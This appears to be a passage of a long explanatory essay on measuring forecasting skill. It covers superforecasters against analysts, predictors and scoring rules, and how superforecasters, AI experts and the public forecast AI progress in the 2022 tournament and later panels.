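Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Values around 0.15 are small by the usual standards. They are small here because some questions are far harder than others, so scores vary much more between questions than between crowds. Comparing the crowds within each question removes that variation, and the elite advantage is then more than four times its standard error. The elite crowd's error was about a fifth lower over a season, although the ordinary crowd could easily be closer to the truth on any one question.

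The choice between a market and a poll mattered much less, and the difference was not statistically significant. More sophisticated averaging also did not make up for weaker forecasters. The ordinary teams' best algorithm, which gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a middling one and extremized the result, scored 0.102, while a plain average of the superforecasters scored 0.083. A plain average of only two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people, scored 0.088, still much better than the 0.114 for a plain average of all 430 ordinary team members. This fits the theory that a few skilled people can be enough.

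Both kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from being better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, since the project chose its superforecasters on earlier seasons' questions and tested them on new ones, but it does not isolate skill. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new to the project that season, while the superforecasters had at least a season's practice. The average superforecaster also answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Some of the advantage must come from experience and effort, and ordinary forecasters who worked as hard might have closed part of the gap.

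A market's design can also affect its accuracy. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders either to a market where they traded with each other or to one where they traded with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The automated market's Brier score was 14% lower, and its advantage was largest soon after a question opened and on questions with few traders.

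### Superforecasters against experts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. The journalist David Ignatius published a version of it in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech, Yagudin and their consultancy Arb (2022) looked for the evidence behind the claim while searching for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts, and they found surprisingly few such studies.

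People usually trace the claim to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and colleagues. (A different Goldstein worked on the fantasy soccer study.) In that unpublished study, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified market in which analysts traded.

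The two sides differed in how their forecasts were combined as well as in who made them. The project's method, "All Surveys Logit", took recent forecasts from a poll, gave more weight to people with good records and test scores, and extremized the result. The analysts' forecast was simply the market price. Goldstein's team also chose the project's method after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, though several others came within 2% of it. The methods are more similar when the analysts' market is compared with the project's own market. Leech and Yagudin wrote in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that the amateurs' advantage in that comparison was 10% and not statistically significant. A plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

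Leech and Yagudin conclude that the algorithm probably accounts for part of the 34.7%. Tim Oliver, a commenter on their review, objected that nobody has separated the algorithm's effect from the other differences, such as the gift cards that the project's volunteers received. He is right that we can't tell from the data how large that part is.

Oliver also pointed out that the amateurs were not all superforecasters. The pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin had written "superforecasters" in their summary and corrected it. They then asked Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, which confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group.

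The company published a longer reply by two of its employees, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They wrote that the company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, and that loose wording on its own website had added to the confusion. As an indirect comparison, they noted that in the following year a market of superforecasters was statistically tied with All Surveys Logit, the method that had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before. This comparison is weak because the two results come from different years and different questions, and a statistical tie doesn't show that two methods are equally accurate. They also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so he may have had other results in mind.

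Despite the correction, Atanasov and colleagues still cited Goldstein's study in 2024 as evidence that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

It is also unclear how expert the analysts were. Christian Ruhl, another commenter, observed that intelligence analysts specialize, and that they chose which questions to answer on the classified market. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the other famous source on experts, has a similar problem. Leech found that its "dilettantes" were mostly experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own area, and that both they and the specialists did far better than undergraduates. Many readers instead remember the book as showing that well-informed generalists match experts.

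A fairer test would compare a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts on the same questions. Leech and Yagudin found one such study, an unpublished project by the forecasting company Hypermind on 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

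Together, these studies suggest that skilled forecasters have a small advantage over experts, or tie with them. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to the review that using both is sensible. IFP gives a good reason to want forecasters even if the best experts are better. Policymakers can find the best forecasters by their public scores, but most experts have no such scores, so policymakers end up with a typical expert. Secret information can still be decisive. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while the open crowd on Metaculus did not go above 50% until mid-February 2022. Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in politics, a possibility that only forecasts about AI can test.

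### Five kinds of evidence about skill

A tournament organizer may need to identify good forecasters before a season of results is available. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 measures that might do this and sorted them into five families. They tested the most promising on 515 Good Judgment Project members who had worked alone. For each person, they split the questions at random into two halves, computed a measure on one half and correlated it with accuracy on the other. They correlated test scores and résumé details with accuracy directly, because those don't depend on the questions. In this table, a higher correlation always means a stronger link to better accuracy.

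| Family | Measure | How to compute it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Standardized Brier score | Squared error, compared with others on the same question | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | Discrimination | How well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Calibration | Match between probabilities and frequencies | 0.36 |
| Intersubjective | Proxy score | Squared gap between a person's forecast and the crowd's | 0.60 |
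| Behavioral | Small updates | Average size of a person's changes to a forecast | 0.45 |
| Behavioral | Frequent updates | Number of different forecasts per question, on a log scale | 0.32 |
| Behavioral | Bold first forecasts | Distance of the first forecast from even odds | 0.15 |
| Dispositional | Fluid intelligence | Average of four tests of reasoning and number skills | 0.27 |
| Dispositional | Open-minded thinking | Questionnaire | 0.10 |
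| Expertise | Political knowledge | Share of quiz questions right | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Advanced degree | Yes or no | About 0 |
| Expertise | Self-rated expertise | Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.00 |

Squaring a measure's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the variation in accuracy that it explains. A forecaster's past record explains 55%, an intelligence test explains about 7%, and self-rated expertise explains none.

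Past accuracy is the best guide to who will forecast well, but the correlation of 0.74 overstates its value. The two halves came from the same seasons, so people who were keen in one were keen in the other. The correlation from one season to the next is nearer 0.45, which is more relevant when choosing forecasters for next year. Scores on people's last forecasts for each question were also more stable than scores on their first (0.83 against 0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that last forecasts partly measure how much effort people put into updating, which is a steady habit.

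The behavioral measures need only a log of what people did on the site. Accurate forecasters changed their minds often and by small amounts. A person whose first forecast is good has less to correct, so making smaller changes wouldn't necessarily improve anyone's forecasts. People who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because they divided their effort among too many questions. In other studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, forecasters whose written explanations referred to comparable past cases did better, and those who wrote more about the future did worse. Another study included some questions that had no correct answer, and people who skipped those tended to be more accurate on the rest (a correlation of 0.46).

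Among the dispositional measures, tests predicted accuracy better than questionnaires did. Two free tests, of numeracy and of the ability to resist an obvious wrong answer, predicted accuracy as well as a set of four that included two commercial tests. Tetlock's 2005 book emphasized the difference between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes among his experts were better calibrated. In the Good Judgment Project, however, scores on the fox scale had no significant relation to accuracy. People who rated themselves as conscientious did slightly worse than others.

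Expertise was the weakest predictor of accuracy. People's ratings of their own expertise were almost perfectly consistent from one set of questions to another, yet had no relation to their accuracy. Physicians who had worked on a clinical trial were no more accurate at predicting its results than physicians who had not. A standard measure of a researcher's citations had no correlation with accuracy in one study and a weak correlation of 0.15 in another. In Tetlock's book, the experts whom officials and journalists consulted most were more overconfident. Degrees had no correlation with accuracy either, but everyone in the project already had a bachelor's degree, and a comparison that included people without one might have found a difference. Nearly all of this evidence comes from politics and economics, and expertise may matter more in subjects that demand more technical knowledge.

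Combining measures helps identify good forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted a regression that drops measures that add too little to prediction. Without outcome data, the most useful measure was how close a person's first forecasts were to the crowd's, followed by how bold those forecasts were. Updating habits and intelligence added a little. A person can be both close to the crowd and bold by taking the same side with more confidence. Such people do well when the crowd's forecast is too cautious, as averages often are. Closeness and boldness remained useful even when the regression included past accuracy on dozens of questions.

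### How long a record has to be

A measure's reliability is the correlation one would expect between two separate measurements of the same people. In the Good Judgment data, two sets of about 21 questions each gave a reliability of roughly 0.74. A standard formula from psychological testing extends this to other numbers of questions. If one question has reliability r₁, then n similar questions have:

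reliability = n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

A reliability of 0.74 at 21 questions implies that the reliability of a single question, r₁, is about 0.12, so one question is a very weak test of skill. Eleven questions give a reliability of about 0.6, 50 give 0.87 and 100 give 0.93. These figures are consistent with the rule of thumb in the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the project, that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

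The formula assumes that skill stays the same and that the questions are unrelated. The lower correlations between seasons suggest that the first assumption fails. People lose interest, the subjects change, and a ranking based on 100 questions goes out of date. A record with more questions is a better measure of a forecaster's past skill, but it doesn't guarantee that the person still forecasts well.

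Item response models try to get more out of each question. In the simplest common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people whose skill is near b. On a question with b = 0 and a = 2, an average person (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a strong one (θ = 1) has an 88% chance, so a correct answer is good evidence of skill. If a is 0.2, the chances are 50% and 55%, and getting it right is mostly luck. The model estimates all the θ, a and b values jointly from everyone's answers. For probability forecasts, researchers replace right and wrong with a transformed Brier score, and they can add a term for how much time the question has left.

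When Atanasov and Himmelstein applied such a model to the project's data, its skill estimates from one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.89 with its estimates from the other half, but only 0.22 with standardized Brier scores on the other half. The model was evidently measuring something stable that was not quite accuracy in the ordinary sense. They think these models work best when most people answer most questions, and they recommend the simpler standardized score for open platforms, where people choose which questions to answer.

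### Tests that take an hour

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to replace the season-long tournament with a short exam. Their *Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes about an hour and has two parts. The first consists of cognitive tasks, some familiar, such as continuing a pattern, and others new, such as updating a probability when fresh evidence arrives or noticing that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. The second consists of real forecasting questions about uncertain quantities. For each, a person gives five increasing values that describe a probability distribution, as Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. The test compares these answers with forecasts collected earlier from other people, so a large crowd doesn't have to take it at the same time. The full result is available only after the questions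 resolve, which takes a month or more.

Accounts differ on how well the test works. In two successive versions of the paper's abstract, it explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy. Telling the Future gives more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. The figure may have changed between drafts. The 75% is remarkably high. If accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.74, as they did over half of a Good Judgment Project member's questions, even a perfect measure of skill could explain only 74% of their variation, because the rest is noise. Himmelstein and colleagues must have used a less noisy measure of accuracy or corrected for the noise. An employer who gave candidates the test and then scored their next twenty forecasts should expect a weaker relationship.

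The test is better at ruling people out than at finding the very best forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues report that the top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, and that two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 1,000 people applied and 20 of them would earn superforecaster status in a full tournament, keeping the top quarter on the test would leave 250 people, including about 13 of the 20. The tournament would then be much cheaper to run, but it would exclude about seven of the people the organizer most wants.

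In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests the narrower skill of following the rules of probability. A person who gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning and an 80% chance of not winning is incoherent, and so is someone who thinks rain and wind together are more likely than rain. In three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale also forecast better, and the scale explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other trait or demographic measure the researchers collected. In an earlier test with 75 forecasters, described by Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 for the 18-item version and 0.39 for a 9-item version. A coherent forecaster can still be wrong, but incoherent answers always contain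 a mistake, which the scale can detect before the outcome is known.

Researchers have also made cognitive testing adaptive. A computer uses an item response model to choose the most informative next test based on the person's earlier results, so strong candidates skip the easy tests. In a second, independent dataset, scores from the chosen tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy. Adaptive testing shortens the exam, but it can't measure anything the underlying tests miss.

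### Using the crowd as the answer key

An intersubjective score is available even sooner than an exam result, because it replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. If c is the crowd's combined forecast and p is one person's, the proxy score is (p − c)². When the crowd says 70%, a person who says 80% scores 0.01 and one who says 20% scores 0.25. Another version, the expected Brier score, asks what Brier score the person would get on average if the crowd's probability were correct:

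c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term does not depend on p, so the two versions rank people identically on any one question. In a third version, people predict what the crowd, or a separate group of proven forecasters, will say.

Scoring forecasters against a crowd's forecast can work better than scoring them against outcomes, at least at first. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and Ann forecasts 70% while Bob forecasts 50%. Bob's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, while Ann's is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Bob therefore beats Ann 30% of the time, even though her forecast is exactly right. Her average advantage is only 0.04 per question, so she would need about 57 independent questions like this one to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If the crowd's forecast is 68%, a proxy score based on distance from that forecast puts her ahead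 on the first question.

*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tests this idea in a simulation and in a study of 894 people, who gave their own forecasts and predicted those of others. In both, the intersubjective scores measured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. Earlier results were positive but less striking. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of 175 people and 11 events in which proxy scores on some of the events correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on the others. In the Good Judgment Project, when researchers compared two people on 30 questions, the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

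Proxy scores can mislead when the crowd shares a mistake. If the crowd in the example says 55%, Bob's proxy score is 0.0025 and Ann's is 0.0225, so Bob looks like the better forecaster. He comes out ahead whenever the crowd forecast is below 60%. Adding questions doesn't help if the crowd makes the same kind of mistake on all of them, because people who share the mistake keep getting better scores. Someone who correctly disagrees with everyone else gets the worst score. In the study of 175 people, the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones, and the researchers warned that the scores might miss accurate people with unusual views.

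There are partial remedies. Surrogate scoring, a method related to proxy scoring, estimates the crowd's bias and corrects for it, and it was slightly better at choosing top forecasters across 14 datasets. An organizer can also use superforecasters as the reference crowd, or give credit for boldness as well as agreement. Collecting forecasts before people can see the crowd's forecast also helps, because otherwise they can score well by copying it.

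All of these checks relied on questions that eventually resolved. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters also knew the project would score them on real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect intersubjective scores to be most valuable in tournaments about distant risks, where some questions run for up to a hundred years. On those questions, a crowd could share a mistake for decades before any outcome revealed it.

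## How superforecasters and AI experts did on AI questions

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions about AI progress. Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. In later panels, forecasters again underestimated progress, but superforecasters were not always further off than experts. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did.

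### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. They competed partly in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree about the risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the groups did not converge.

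By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

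| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad figures as answers to a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The logarithmic scores are ln 0.023 = −3.77 for the superforecasters and ln 0.086 = −2.45 for the experts, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The Brier scores are close together because both are near the worst possible score of 1. The experts do better by comparison on the logarithmic score because they thought gold was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

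The benchmark figures presumably measure how much probability each group put on a score at least as high as the actual one. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. It would be 7% or lower about one time in fourteen, so the MMLU figure could be bad luck. Four low numbers out of four are harder to attribute to luck, unless the questions were so closely related that they effectively counted as one.

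Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts who forecast within their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The climate questions help explain why the superforecasters matched the experts overall despite doing so badly on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts in both subjects, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

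Combining the forecasts mattered much more than which group made them. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Superforecasters and AI experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

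Individual participants did not beat two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes these results to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Mechanical rules are hard to beat on such questions, so the results don't show that extrapolation always wins.

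The organizers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions could help identify whose long-term views to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The accuracy scores came from only 38 questions, many of them easy, so they were probably noisy enough to hide a weak relationship, though a strong one should have shown up. The experts' better AI forecasts therefore do not by themselves support their higher estimates of long-run AI risk. A sharper comparison will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

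### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people about once a month and will run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey contains five or six questions, with background data and rules for resolving them. Depending on the question, panelists give a probability, a single number or three percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, although the panel pays superforecasters half as much as experts.

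The two groups mostly gave similar forecasts in those first surveys. Where they disagreed, the superforecasters tended to expect less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collected outcomes for several of the panel's questions. He writes about AI and has been a panelist since August 2025. Together with the institute's own reports, his review gives this picture:

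| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task done 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
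| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Experts 10% | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

All six misses, or likely misses, are in the same direction, but they don't deserve equal weight. The 2030 forecast for FrontierMath was badly wrong, even allowing for Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections to the benchmark. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

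The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, is less reliable. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, matching the 2030 forecast almost at once. Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025. But a reader commented on the institute's article that the set contained just 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The question also resolves on the highest score, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

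Bad background data contributed to another miss. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown panelists a starting value of 2%, and a later draft of the paper behind that value gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who expected AI use to double from 2% would have been 1.7 percentage points too low, about the same as the 2.1-point gap between the starting value and the later midpoint.

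### A Millennium Prize Problem and a wording error

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven unsolved problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2025, when the panel asked whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts, so this question doesn't show which group forecasts better. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. If the question resolves as yes on that basis, the Brier scores for the three expert forecasts will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. These would not be three independent results, because a single event would settle all three forecasts.

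Murphy and colleagues found that panelists who gave high probabilities often cited, in their written reasons, a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as company talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The solution came from OpenAI, 20 months after the DeepMind statement. On this question, the statement was better evidence than many panelists thought.

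The first version of the panel's report misdescribed another of its results. The survey asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to then. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The average expert answered 23% for rapid, which the report described as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. But the experts were predicting a share of the vote, not the probability of an outcome. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" would give that answer while seeing almost no chance of it winning the vote. Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording. The figures of 23% for experts, 14% for superforecasters and 26% for the public are forecasts of how panelists will judge AI progress,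 and only indirectly forecasts of the progress itself.

### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel again estimated how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, as it had in its first survey. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25.

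On some other questions, the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of eight hours or more in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost.

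The panel's eight-hour dates were still cautious, the experts' more so than the superforecasters'. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model completed 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. At the trend rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about 17 months, until the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling time of roughly 8 to 13 months, and the experts' date of 2030 implies 18 to 23 months.

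### Comparing forecasters with company leaders

Todd reviewed forecasts from about 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thought it would have worked well to assume that what these leaders said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

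Todd also scores his own five formal forecasts, counting three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, lower than the median expert. His forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in finding that faster forecasts did better. He is open about his mistakes, but he reviewed only a few forecasts and chose them himself.

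The comparison with company leaders is the weakest part because they didn't answer the panel's questions. Murphy and colleagues collected leaders' public statements instead, and warned that they could not compare these directly with the panel's forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a claim with no rule for deciding whether it has come true. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd's rule is also hard to prove wrong, because stretching a three-year forecast by a factor of between one and three gives a range of three to nine years. Leaders have inside information, as the Navier–Stokes case suggests, but they also have products to sell.

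Forecasts from outside the companies also sometimes overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their detailed 2025 scenario of rapid progress. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But their revenue forecast was too low. They predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

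### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed published AI researchers about when AI will reach various milestones. They ran the first survey in 2016 and further rounds in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. These surveys include many more specialists than the panel does, but give them weaker incentives to be accurate. Murphy and colleagues note that the surveys usually paid people for taking part, regardless of how accurate their answers were. In the 2016 round, respondents also had less experience and fewer citations than non-respondents.

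The researchers' combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then moved to 2047 in the 2023 round. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Forecasters who took full account of what they knew would be as likely to lengthen their next estimate as to shorten it. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters adjusted too little each time, although a run of surprises could produce the same pattern.

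Mathematics provides the clearest check on the researchers' milestone dates. In the December 2024 round, published in 2026, more than 1,000 researchers predicted when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey, around 28 years before that date, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The panel's experts were closer. They gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a median date before then. That comparison is indirect, because the panel answered half a year later and its question also counted cases where AI only gave substantial help.

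Todd says he failed to predict the advance because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Many researchers may have thought the same. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Why the generalists missed

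One explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well in politics, where dramatic change is rarer than it seems from the news, and it presumably helped them on hydrogen. On AI it can lead to forecasts of far too little change. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over five years, 11% annual growth multiplies spending by 1.7, and 34% multiplies it by 4.3. The tournament's experts, a mixed group who did not all work on AI, were also low, at 5.7% to 19.5%.

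Trend extrapolation did at least as well as the human forecasters in the tournament, so relying on the past can't fully explain their errors. Part of the difficulty is choosing which trend to continue. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark, where a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in a year, extrapolating from that rise by adding two percentage points a year gives a forecast of 14% after five more years. Doubling the odds each year, as the rise suggests, gives about 60%.

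A lack of domain knowledge is another plausible explanation. In 2022 the experts put more than twice as much probability on the outcomes as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' predictions about their own field also fit this explanation. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel's February 2026 report covered when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

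Other results fit less well with the idea that technical knowledge improves forecasts. If it made a large difference, the panel's computer scientists should have forecast differently from its economists, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the kinds of expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict the best score on MATH by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%, and AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did well, with the results for MATH and MMLU falling at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges. His knowledge of the subject may have helped him, but so may having just watched a set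 of forecasts fail.

The 2022 forecasts were also old by the time they resolved. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. ChatGPT came out a month later. The score for Olympiad gold therefore reflects what people believed almost three years before the question resolved. Superforecasters could not keep updating as they usually do, and the horizon was much longer than for most Good Judgment Project questions. Experts faced the same deadline, so the delay can better explain why both groups were too low than why superforecasters were lower.

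### What a few linked questions can show

MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and Olympiad gold came from the same line of technology, so the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives a similar example, a question about whether mpox would spread, asked separately for 15 countries.

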